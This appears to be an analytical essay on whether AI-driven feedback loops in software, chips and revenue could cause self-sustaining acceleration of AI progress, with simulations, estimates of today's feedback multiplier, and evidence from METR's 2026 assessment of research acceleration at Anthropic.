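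The working paper's matrix contains elasticities instead of gains per round, and it can cover many sectors. Cunningham and colleagues explain that acceleration again requires a dominant eigenvalue above one.

The example also assumes that all rounds take the same time. Suppose that software gains take three months to produce further gains, while every chip gain takes three years to arrive. The first software gain of 10 then grows to almost 50 in three years and nearly stops. The resulting chip gain of 15 leads to another 60 units of software gains, and the chip and software gains together lead to a further chip gain of 27. Each chip gain is 1.8 times the last, so the process sustains itself, but only at the pace of chip production.

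In their 2025 report, Davidson and colleagues call a similar case the "bumpy scenario". Software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid burst, then progress slows, and a slower explosion involving chips follows. They also describe a faster scenario in which the software burst is large enough for AI to find much quicker ways to build chips and factories. That is possible, but the AI would have to find them before the burst faded.

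### A singularity within six years

The 2026 working paper includes a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. The simulation reaches a singularity within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors. Software research makes up most of the automated work, but the 5% matters because it includes research on computer hardware. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, explains that the difficulty of finding new ideas has risen much more slowly in hardware than elsewhere. Automating a task in hardware research therefore does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in producing final goods.

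If AI automated the same share of tasks in every sector, the threshold would be only 13%. Automating 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate. But if automation were just above the threshold, output could still take many decades to reach the singularity.

These low figures depend on how the model combines tasks. It uses a Cobb-Douglas formula, equivalent to setting σ to one in Tadepalli's model, so human work never becomes a hard limit. If AI does 5% of the tasks, and we ignore machines and buildings, a hundredfold increase in AI labor raises output by 26%, and a millionfold increase doubles it. If σ were 0.5, unlimited AI labor on those tasks would raise output by at most 11%.

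The economists acknowledge that such bottlenecks are important and can make growth trail off, but they also show that explosive growth remains possible if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Nobody knows how fast that would happen across the whole economy. The six-year simulation leaves bottlenecks out, so it shows only how strong the combined loops could be under favorable assumptions.

### Can revenue pay for the next round?

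Money gives a company another way to turn better AI into more compute. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make better models. Cunningham and colleagues add this to the software loop. Progress accelerates if these three strengths add up to more than one:

Software loop + revenue spent on training compute and data + revenue spent on research compute > 1

Suppose the software loop has a strength of 0.8, and a 1% gain in either algorithmic efficiency or training compute raises revenue by 0.2%. If the company's investment in compute rises in proportion to revenue, and 1% more research compute supports 0.5% more efficiency, the two revenue loops have strengths of 0.2 and 0.1. Adding the software loop brings the total to 1.1. If revenue rises by only 0.1%, the total is 0.95. The total reaches 1 when revenue rises by about 0.13%.

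The figure depends greatly on whose income we count. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold per year, while efficiency multiplied by training compute has grown about tenfold. Dividing the growth rates gives 0.48% more revenue per 1% improvement, well above the line. For the whole economy, Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, who on average expected AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8% over three years. If AI kept improving tenfold per year, that would be about 0.001% more output per 1% improvement, which adds almost nothing to the loop.

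Neither figure is a good estimate of cause and effect. Revenue also grows because customers slowly adopt models that already exist, and some of one company's new customers come from its rivals. The executives were guessing, and may not have expected AI to improve that much. Still, the gap shows that a company can finance rapid growth while AI is a small part of the economy, but not indefinitely. If an industry's revenue started at 0.1% of world output and tripled every year, it would exceed all of world output in a little over six years. Cunningham and colleagues call this running "out of GDP". To avoid it, AI would have to make the rest of the economy grow much faster too.

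For now, investors pay for most of what AI companies spend, so the loop can run before revenue is high enough to fund it. But it could stop if investors lost confidence, even while the technology was still improving. Proponents can reasonably reply that investment is still low compared with what AI might be worth. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the *GATE* model supports much larger investments in AI.

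### Factories and power

More money doesn't immediately produce more chips. In June 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said customers wanted more than the company could supply (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). Memory chips are also scarce. Financial Express' *AI demand could outstrip chip supply for ‘years’, TSMC CEO warns* reports that the manufacturer SK Hynix expected lead times to stretch to 2028. One AI company can still outbid another for chips, but when all of them have more to spend, part of the money just raises prices.

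In remarks quoted in Culpium's *TSMC to Musk*, Wei told investors that a new chip factory takes two to three years to build and another one or two to reach full production. Six years therefore allows one generation of new factories, or two at most. A singularity on the simulation's schedule would have to come mainly from software, better chip technology and factories already under construction.

Chipmakers also have to commit money years before they know whether there will be enough demand. TSMC planned to invest $60–64 billion in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Earlier in the year, when the plan was $52–56 billion, Wei admitted he was "very nervous" when asked whether AI demand was real, Tom's Hardware reported. If chipmakers wait for proof of demand before they build, the loop takes even longer.

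The chips also need electricity. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for power capacity at a single data center has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. AI hardware becomes about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so if the electricity supply stopped growing, replacing old chips with new ones could still raise computing power by roughly 40% per year. Part of the hardware loop would continue, but much more slowly than in recent years.

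New power equipment is also slow to arrive. Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up* lists typical waits of two to four years for large gas turbines and one to three years for large transformers. Companies can order this equipment while chip factories are under construction, so the delays can overlap. TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* (2026) explains that US grid data point to local constraints rather than a nationwide shortage, so a developer may be able to build elsewhere. But local residents can stop a project even where there is enough power. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 US data center projects canceled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

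## How fast and how far would the loop run?

New chip factories take years to build, but a software loop might complete a round in months or weeks. The feedback multiplier doesn't determine how long each round takes or how many rounds happen before the improvements run out.

Cycle time can be an optimization target of its own, because shorter rounds of self-improvement could speed up progress enormously even if each round gained no more than before. Suppose each round makes an AI 10% better. After a year, the AI would be 1.1 times as good with one round a year, about 1.5 times as good with a round every three months, about 3 times with a round every month, and about 142 times with a round every week.

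Some parts of AI development have much shorter cycles than others. In the examples from *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, improving pretraining takes months, and changing the software around a model takes seconds. Each of the fastest loops covers only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so its gains will probably run out soon if everything else stays the same, as with the agents that rewrote their own code around a frozen model.

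Doubling time is a poor substitute for cycle time because it depends on both the length of a round and the size of its gain. A loop that doubles efficiency every month has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two months, but the first feeds its improvements back into research twice as often.

### What a singularity requires

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) made an early calculation of how shorter cycles could lead to runaway progress. The cost of computing was halving about every four years. He assumed that the speed of this decline was proportional to the number of computer scientists, and that people could eventually buy artificial ones. Once the artificial scientists as a group were as productive as the human ones, costs would halve every two years, making further artificial scientists cheaper.

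*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a simplified example in which AI supplies all the labor. Each doubling of computing speed halves the time the next one takes. If the first doubling takes two years, infinitely many fit into four years, as in Chalmers' example of machines that build faster machines.

In Solomonoff's own version, the date of the singularity depends on spending. If a year's budget could initially buy as much computing power as the whole human computer science community has, the singularity comes after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth a little over 21. His equations go to infinity at the singularity, which he took as a sign that they would break down. He predicted only that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold during the 11 years in the middle case.

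Some economists reject any model with a singularity because nobody can have infinite knowledge. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) replies that such a model can still describe growth accurately until something it leaves out becomes important.

Real AI development happens in separate rounds, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that such a process has a singularity only if it meets two conditions:

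- Cycle times shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time.
- The gains add up to an unlimited total, even if each is smaller than the last.

If the first round takes a year and each later round is 10% shorter than the one before, infinitely many rounds would take ten years in total, which meets the first condition. But if the second round takes half a year, the third a third of a year, the fourth a quarter and so on, the total has no limit, although the first million rounds would take only about 14 years.

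Larger gains can't compensate for failing the first condition. If no round can take less than a week, an AI can complete only finitely many by any date, and each adds a finite amount, so the level never becomes infinite. Growth can still be faster than exponential. If each round raises the level by the square of its current value, a level that starts at 1 rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after five rounds. If the same rule applied continuously instead of in rounds, the level would reach infinity in the time that the first round takes. Jones's law gives a singularity whenever r is above one because it assumes that every gain affects research immediately.

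An example adapted from the same paper shows how little a singularity can matter in practice. Two loops start at level 1. In the first, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies the level A by 2^A. In the second, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds 1/n to the level. Only the second has a singularity, about a hundred years after the start. But the first reaches a level with 620 digits in a little over two years, by which time the second has roughly tripled.

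A more realistic takeoff might have several phases. Progress is exponential at first, at a rate that human researchers set. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter and the growth rate rises. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress settles into a much faster exponential, then slows as the remaining improvements become scarce. The middle phase could look like the approach to a singularity. If efficiency grew by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on, it would rise about 310-fold in a year but never reach a singularity.

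### Why faster research can't replace a shorter cycle

Burtsev shows that cycle time also limits speed when there is no singularity. A small extra gain in AI's research ability grows over successive rounds if his reproduction number is above one, but its growth rate can't exceed:

ln(reproduction number) ÷ delay

The delay is the length of one cycle. Under the formula, the loop can multiply an extra gain by the reproduction number at most once per cycle. Burtsev used a delay of six months in his main simulations.

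| Reproduction number | Delay | Maximum growth of an extra gain per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6 months | 1.44-fold | 23 months |
| 1.2 | 1 month | 8.9-fold | 3.8 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 4-fold | 6 months |
| 2 | 1 month | 4,096-fold | 1 month |

These figures describe the extra gain, not the AI's total efficiency. If the reproduction number is 1.2 and the delay is six months, a discovery that makes an AI 1% more efficient than it would otherwise have been could put it at most 1.44% ahead a year later. Cutting the delay to one month would raise that limit more than increasing the reproduction number to 2 would.

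The actual growth rate approaches the limit only when research is very fast. If efficiency triples every year, β is 0.5, the reproduction number is 1.2, and the delay is six months, Burtsev's equation implies that an extra gain grows by only about 9% per year. Ten times faster research would raise this to 31%, and the limit is 44% however fast research becomes. Without the delay, the same tenfold speedup would make an extra gain triple every year.

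A loop could therefore pass the threshold without a visible jump in progress. A company that wanted a fast takeoff would get less and less from buying more research unless it also shortened the cycle.

### Making training runs shorter

Retraining is probably the most important practical limit on how quickly each cycle can run. A better training method makes AI researchers more capable only after a new training run, which takes about three months. Better tools or prompts help sooner, but they may not be enough to keep progress going.

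Forethought argues that AI companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If a run takes two months and training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company could use a factor of 10 to train a more capable model and the remaining factor of 3 to finish in 20 days. If every run is shorter than the last, retraining delays an explosion but doesn't prevent it. Companies would have a strong reason to shorten runs if models became outdated within weeks. Forethought considers it an open question whether runs could keep getting shorter without sacrificing too much progress.

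A companion note, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), estimates how much this strategy would delay acceleration. Its central guess is that, without retraining, software has to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, the company needs a sixth doubling to halve the length of a training run, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining slows the most explosive takeoffs the most. In an extreme scenario where one doubling would have been enough, the company needs two.

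The note also includes a spreadsheet model in which AI takes over research suddenly, while training runs are still long. Software progress starts at about ten times its early 2025 speed. The table shows how many months pass before the model reaches a singularity.

| Doublings of software before the pace doubles | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
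| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining roughly doubles or triples the time here, partly because of the wait and partly because the model with retraining also takes half the compute away from research. The 20% estimate seems more relevant if AI takes over research gradually, as it has so far, because companies then have time to shorten their training runs. If they don't, an explosion in less than ten months looks unlikely.

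### How much better could software get?

A process with shorter cycles also reaches its limits sooner. In Burtsev's model, the reproduction number falls to zero as the remaining improvements run out, so a loop can sustain itself for a while and then fade. In one of his illustrative simulations, the number rises slightly above one and drops back below it before AI reaches human level. The progress made during that phase still lets AI reach the level he labels superintelligence after 25 years instead of 96. A new architecture could make more improvements possible and start another burst.

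*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, tries to estimate how far away the limits are. It starts from an AI that can do all AI research and assumes that training this AI takes 10^28 calculations. By one estimate, a human brain performs about 10^24 calculations over a lifetime of learning. Matching human learning efficiency would then be a 10,000-fold improvement. Because both figures are uncertain, the paper uses a range from 100-fold to 1,000,000-fold.

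Human learning isn't the limit either. The brain has around 100 trillion connections but, on a rough count, takes in only about a billion pieces of data in 30 years. Language models of that size would learn far more efficiently with more data. The paper lists this and six other possible advantages over human learning:

| Possible advantage | Guessed improvement |
|---|---|
| Enough data for the size of the brain | 10- to 100,000-fold |
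| Studying only relevant material | 3- to 10-fold |
| Better learning material | 3- to 300-fold |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3- to 100-fold |
| Combining the strengths of different people's brains | 3- to 10-fold |
| Better learning algorithms | 3- to 30-fold |
| Better communication between copies | 3- to 10-fold |

These multiply to between about 7,000-fold and 90 trillion-fold. Davidson and Houlden lowered the top of the range to 10 billion-fold because the original figure seemed extreme and might count some gains twice. Adding the gap between AI and human learning leaves room for 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of improvement.

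Such gains would be far larger than any that researchers have measured. The computing needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, and even that is less than three orders of magnitude. But that figure measures how much less computing a model needs to reach the same performance. The estimated limits concern how much more capable a model could become with the same training compute, and there might be more room for that kind of gain.

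How long acceleration lasts depends on the starting value of r and how far software is from its limit. In the simulation, r falls steadily as software approaches the limit and reaches zero there. If the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away and r starts at 1.2, r drops below one after efficiency has improved only about 70 times. If r starts at 3, that happens after an improvement of about 20 million times. The steady decline is an assumption, and returns could instead fall sharply early on or stay high until software is close to the limit.

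### Three years of progress in one

The simulation begins when AI takes over all the research, with 30 AI systems in place of each human researcher and each system thinking 30 times as fast. The supply of chips stays fixed, and nobody pauses the process to check that it is safe. Davidson and Houlden then draw the inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
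| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Orders of magnitude to the limits | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings of research speed per doubling of AI labor | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The estimate of the initial speed-up comes partly from a survey of five researchers, whose estimates for AI progress as a whole were between 2 and 20 times. Their geometric mean was 5, which implies a tenfold speed-up for software if software accounts for half of progress. A simple formula for research gave 15. Davidson and Houlden settled on a median of 8, partly because less capable AI would already have made some of the easier discoveries.

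The value of r comes from a longer chain of adjustments, several of which Forethought also made. It starts at 1.4, an estimate for computer vision, and rises to 4 to account for more capable models and better post-training. It then falls to 3 because the compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers couldn't keep finding easy ideas at new scales of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns should decline by the time AI takes over the research. Most of these adjustments are much larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold of 1, so a different judgment about any of them could change the forecast from acceleration to slowdown.

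The results measure progress against the average pace from 2020 to 2024. Since the simulation counts only software, matching three years of total AI progress takes six years' worth of software progress. The last column of the table, which isn't in the paper, shows how often the initial speed-up would be enough by itself if the pace then stayed constant.

| Total AI progress | Time it takes | Chance in the simulation | Chance from a constant initial speed-up |
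|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 1 year or less | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years | 1 year or less | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years | 4 months or less | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years | 4 months or less | 12% | 0% |

Davidson and Houlden round the first two results to about 60% and 20%. Feedback barely changes either result, apparently because runs in which it speeds up progress roughly balance those in which progress slows down or reaches a limit. Feedback matters much more over four months. It doubles the chance of three years' progress and makes ten years' progress possible, which no initial speed-up in the range could achieve without feedback.

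Three years of progress would be a large change in either case. It took about three years to get from GPT-2 to the first version of ChatGPT, and about three more to get to OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The simulated jump would also start from AI that already matched top human researchers.

Two variants of the simulation give similar results for three years of progress. Adding retraining changes the results by only one or two percentage points. If AI instead speeds up research gradually over five years, the chance of compressing ten years of progress into one rises to 32%, probably because this variant also uses higher values for r and more distant limits.

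Critics objected that the simulation is much more elaborate than the evidence for its inputs justifies. One asked why better learning algorithms should improve on the brain by at most 30-fold instead of 300-fold or 3 million-fold, since known physical limits hardly constrain the figure. Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code, and that most of the paper's length comes from estimating the inputs from several angles. He agreed that the limits were especially speculative, and said he had asked people with relevant expertise to guess the possible gains. But he thought it better to state the guesses openly than to leave them out, because other people can replace them and see what changes.

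The criticism is fair, but better knowledge of the limits would mainly help to predict the most extreme takeoffs. When Davidson moved the most distant possible limit six orders of magnitude further away, the chance of three years' progress in one year barely changed, while the chance of ten years' progress rose by about ten percentage points. The 60% figure depends more on the initial speed-up, which companies may be able to measure as AI takes over more of their research.

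## Is the multiplier above one today?

AI companies have started to publish figures on how much AI speeds up their research. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues used some of these figures to estimate today's multiplier with their three-factor condition. The three factors are the returns to research, how much research effort responds to AI capability, and how much capability responds to efficiency.

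They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts results from many benchmarks on a single scale. Doubling a model's training compute raises its score by about 4.5 points, and they assumed that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. A 1% gain in efficiency would then add about 0.065 points. They set the returns to research, r, at 1 because efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year.

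With an r of 1, research effort has to rise by 1% to produce another 1% gain in efficiency. So the loop sustains itself only if 0.065 points of capability add 1% to research effort, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to sustain the loop.

To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues started from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its programming agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time didn't clearly show that AI sped up engineering at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in a 2026 survey Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, each point raised it by about 9% (1.09^16 ≈ 4).

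This gives a multiplier of about 0.56. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise about 12-fold over the same 16 points.

The answer also depends heavily on r. If inputs still triple each year but efficiency grows tenfold, as Ho estimates for all of training, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point.

| Rise in research productivity over 16 points | Multiplier if r = 1 | Multiplier if r = 2.1 |
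|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| 2-fold | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4-fold | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 12-fold | 1.01 | 2.12 |

But inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started below 1%, so the increase may not have added much to total inputs at first, but it will soon be too large to leave out.

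### Is a fourfold gain believable?

The fourfold figure is probably too high. People are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

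According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a literal fourfold productivity gain would mean that AI is as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour they work now, including in meetings and while thinking. The article considers this very unlikely.

Even if staff really were four times as productive, research wouldn't go four times as fast, because it also needs compute. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt roughly estimates that research speed rises with labor to the power of 0.55. Four times the labor would then give only 2.1 times the speed, and the multiplier would fall from 0.56 to 0.31.

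Kwa (2026), of METR, tried to use the amount of code Anthropic's staff produce instead of surveys. In the second quarter of 2026, they merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helped with nothing else, a standard economic formula gives a gain of √8, or about 2.8-fold.

With an eightfold increase in code, the gain in research is between about 2.75-fold and 2.9-fold, and it barely depends on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. If code is a poor substitute, AI must have made coding at least 23 times faster to produce that much of it, which frees a lot of time for everything else. If it is a good substitute, researchers now spend most of their time coding, so a much smaller speedup is enough to produce the same amount of code.

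Kwa's central estimate is lower, at about 2.5-fold, because AI probably speeds up unimportant code the most. The true figure could be lower still, because AI may write more lines for the same result and researchers now produce things they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool that visualizes how a project's tasks depend on each other. It could also be higher, because the calculation leaves out help with work other than coding. With Greenblatt's formula, a 2.5-fold gain for researchers makes research about 1.7 times as fast, which implies a multiplier of only about 0.2.

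### The latest gains may be larger

All these multipliers are averages since early 2025, but today's multiplier depends on the effect of the next point. If the first 8 of the 16 points added nothing to productivity and the last 8 added all of the fourfold gain, each of those 8 would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect per point to be rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped AI research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, neither of which was useful to researchers. Code output per person also rose late. According to Kwa, it was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, and 8 times in the second.

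By the third quarter it was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to Anthropic's October securities filing. Kwa's method is much less helpful for an increase this large, because its result now ranges from about 4-fold to 12-fold depending on how well code is assumed to replace other work. Such a large, rapid increase also makes it more likely that much of the new code has little value.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

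The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR's staff studied internal data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, spending on AI agents, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. They also held about 15 interviews with key employees.

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

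*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that the newer unreleased models make it hard to argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace, though one could still argue this from the public models alone.

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. For comparison, the median expert in an August 2025 METR pilot study gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, gave an 8% chance.

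METR thinks AI probably caused most of the speedup as of October 2026, but other factors played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Employees said AI sped up their work mostly by assisting them, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

Staff estimates have also gone up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If r is 1 and research productivity really doubled, the loop would be above the threshold as long as the newer model was less than 4.5 ECI points better. But the figures come from informal polls and interviews, so the earlier objections to self-reports apply fully.

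Several things could make METR's estimate too high. Anthropic's index focuses on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI may be improving more slowly at other work. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. METR also gives reasons the estimate could be too low, including signs that some growth rates had recently risen again.

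A new kind of model can also speed up AI progress without any feedback. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated since 2023 on three of its four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which improved about two to three times as fast as other models. METR's baseline already includes some reasoning models, so they can't account for the whole speedup, but Epoch's finding shows why acceleration alone isn't enough to identify its cause.

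### What Anthropic kept secret

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was still free to state its main conclusions.

The redactions affect the question of bottlenecks most, because readers can't see METR's analysis of it. METR found no sign that a shortage of data, compute or new algorithmic ideas would stop progress within the next 12 months. But it wasn't confident in this result, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

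Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. The company's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), explained in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter to a committee of the British Parliament, that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a confidential copy. That seems reasonable, since a confidential copy wouldn't show rivals how to go faster.

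In another case, the private figures were less reassuring than the public ones. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speedup from AI at less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it added that the speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

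### Why a doubled pace isn't enough

Even if METR is exactly right, the multiplier could be well below one. Anthropic's outside inputs, such as chips and staff, keep growing, and feedback adds to the progress they produce. If those inputs keep growing at a steady rate and the multiplier stays constant, progress eventually settles at:

New pace = pace without feedback ÷ (1 − multiplier)

The gains add up like the terms of a shrinking series, so a multiplier of 0.5 is enough to double the pace permanently without self-sustaining acceleration.

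| Speedup from feedback | Multiplier that would eventually produce it |
|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 0.23 |
| 1.9 times | 0.47 |
| 3 times | 0.67 |

If AI caused only 60% of the extra progress in a 1.9-fold speedup, the multiplier would be about 0.28. These figures are close to the productivity estimates' range of roughly 0.2 to 0.6 with an r of 1. That is mildly reassuring, but both methods are very rough.

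However, the formula applies only once the pace has settled, and Anthropic's pace may still be rising. Suppose outside inputs contribute 10 units of progress in every round, and each unit from the previous round adds 0.5 units. Progress per round goes 10, 15, 17.5, 18.8 and levels off at 20. If each unit adds 1.1 units, progress goes 10, 21, 33, 46 and keeps growing. A company that has just doubled its pace could be near the end of the first sequence or in the second round of the second sequence.

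A year of data isn't enough to tell these apart reliably. A pace that kept rising after growth in outside inputs slowed would be evidence for a multiplier above one. METR ruled out an acceleration in training compute as the cause, but training compute was still growing, and a self-sustaining loop has to keep going without that growth.

A multiplier below one today would also be compatible with Tadepalli's simulation. In that simulation, 49% of draws met both conditions for an explosion, but those are long-run conditions, and people still do much of the research.

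### What the companies measure themselves

One of the measures of automation Anthropic has published is the share of its merged code that Claude writes. According to Tom's Hardware, the company said in June that this share was more than 80%, and the October filing put the September figure above 90%. Anthropic warned that the number of lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The share of code is even less informative now, because it can't rise much further however useful the models become.

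Another test measures how much each new model can speed up training code. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This is a huge improvement, but the task has a quick automatic score, and one would expect AI to do best on tasks of that kind. Judgment has improved less. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in an Anthropic comparison, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

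The most relevant measure is the share of research that AI leads. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models. thezvi quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads most of the work by mid-2027 and research is close to fully automated by the end of that year.

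But Claude's share of the work doesn't translate directly into speed. If the 26% were a share of working time, and Claude did all of that work instantly but helped with nothing else, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with the work that people still lead could add more than that. The extrapolation also relies on a few months of data, during which Claude presumably took over the easier work first.

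In October 2026, Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had seen no significant speedup in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company credited more compute and investment.

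Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, nevertheless told an interviewer in November that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company may need increasing help from AI just to keep up its old pace. Anthropic may also use AI more effectively, in which case one company's figures are a poor guide to the industry.

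### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argues that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which would put today's multiplier between 0.1 and 0.2. His chart of the loop's strength uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues. He expects AI to keep improving very quickly by the standards of other technologies, but thinks maintaining that pace takes exponentially more resources.

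The top of his range is easy to defend, because Kwa's estimate of researcher productivity also implies 0.2 once we allow for the compute that research needs. Even at that value, a company whose AI writes nearly all of its code is not necessarily close to an explosion.

METR's report is harder to reconcile with Naam's estimate. If the multiplier were 0.1 to 0.2, feedback would eventually speed up progress by only 11–25%. AI could then account for most of the acceleration only if the true speedup were near the bottom of METR's range. Naam also argued in September that progress wasn't visibly accelerating. Less than six weeks later, METR reported that it was, at least at Anthropic.

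The units of capability cancel in the three-factor condition, so the choice of scale isn't a good reason to reject an estimate like this. Stretching a chart's axis can make the loop look stronger or weaker, but it doesn't change the estimate.

The estimate of the multiplier depends on r and on the period over which productivity is measured. With an r of 2.1 instead of 1, the same productivity data give a multiplier about twice as high. And even if the loop has been weak on average since early 2025, it could be much stronger now. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, that he could be doing the same, and that we need better data.

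### Measurements that would settle it

AI companies could narrow down all three factors with data they already have or could collect. They know how much compute they used to train each model, which outsiders have mostly had to guess since 2024. If they published those figures, outsiders could much better estimate how fast efficiency is growing, and therefore r. But r is hard to calculate while growth is speeding up, so the companies would need to publish a time series instead of a single average.

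AI companies could also publish how much they spend on researchers, experiments, data and running AI for research. If a company divides its budget sensibly, an input's share of the budget equals the elasticity of research effort to that input.

This gives another way to check the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues cite older estimates that imply one more ECI point is worth about as much as running 16–35% more copies of the same AI. If r is 1 and a point is worth 35% more copies, AI researchers would have to take up about half of all research spending before the loop could sustain itself. If a point is worth only 16% more, the loop would fall just short even if they took up the whole budget. Nobody outside the companies knows the current share, and the estimates of what a point is worth are out of date.

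To learn how well people and compute can replace each other, a company could give teams random amounts of each and measure what they achieve. That would be expensive, so a cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The hardest factor to measure is how much a more capable AI adds to research. Comparing researchers who have AI with researchers who don't is no longer practical, because METR found that too many developers refuse to work without it. That comparison would also measure something slightly different, since the multiplier depends on how much more a better AI helps than a worse one. A company could instead randomly assign teams an older or a newer model.

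If the models were five ECI points apart, a gain of 9% per point would make the teams with the newer model about 1.5 times as productive, and a gain of 15% about twice as productive. A trial could plausibly detect a difference that large if it measured finished research over several months rather than lines of code.
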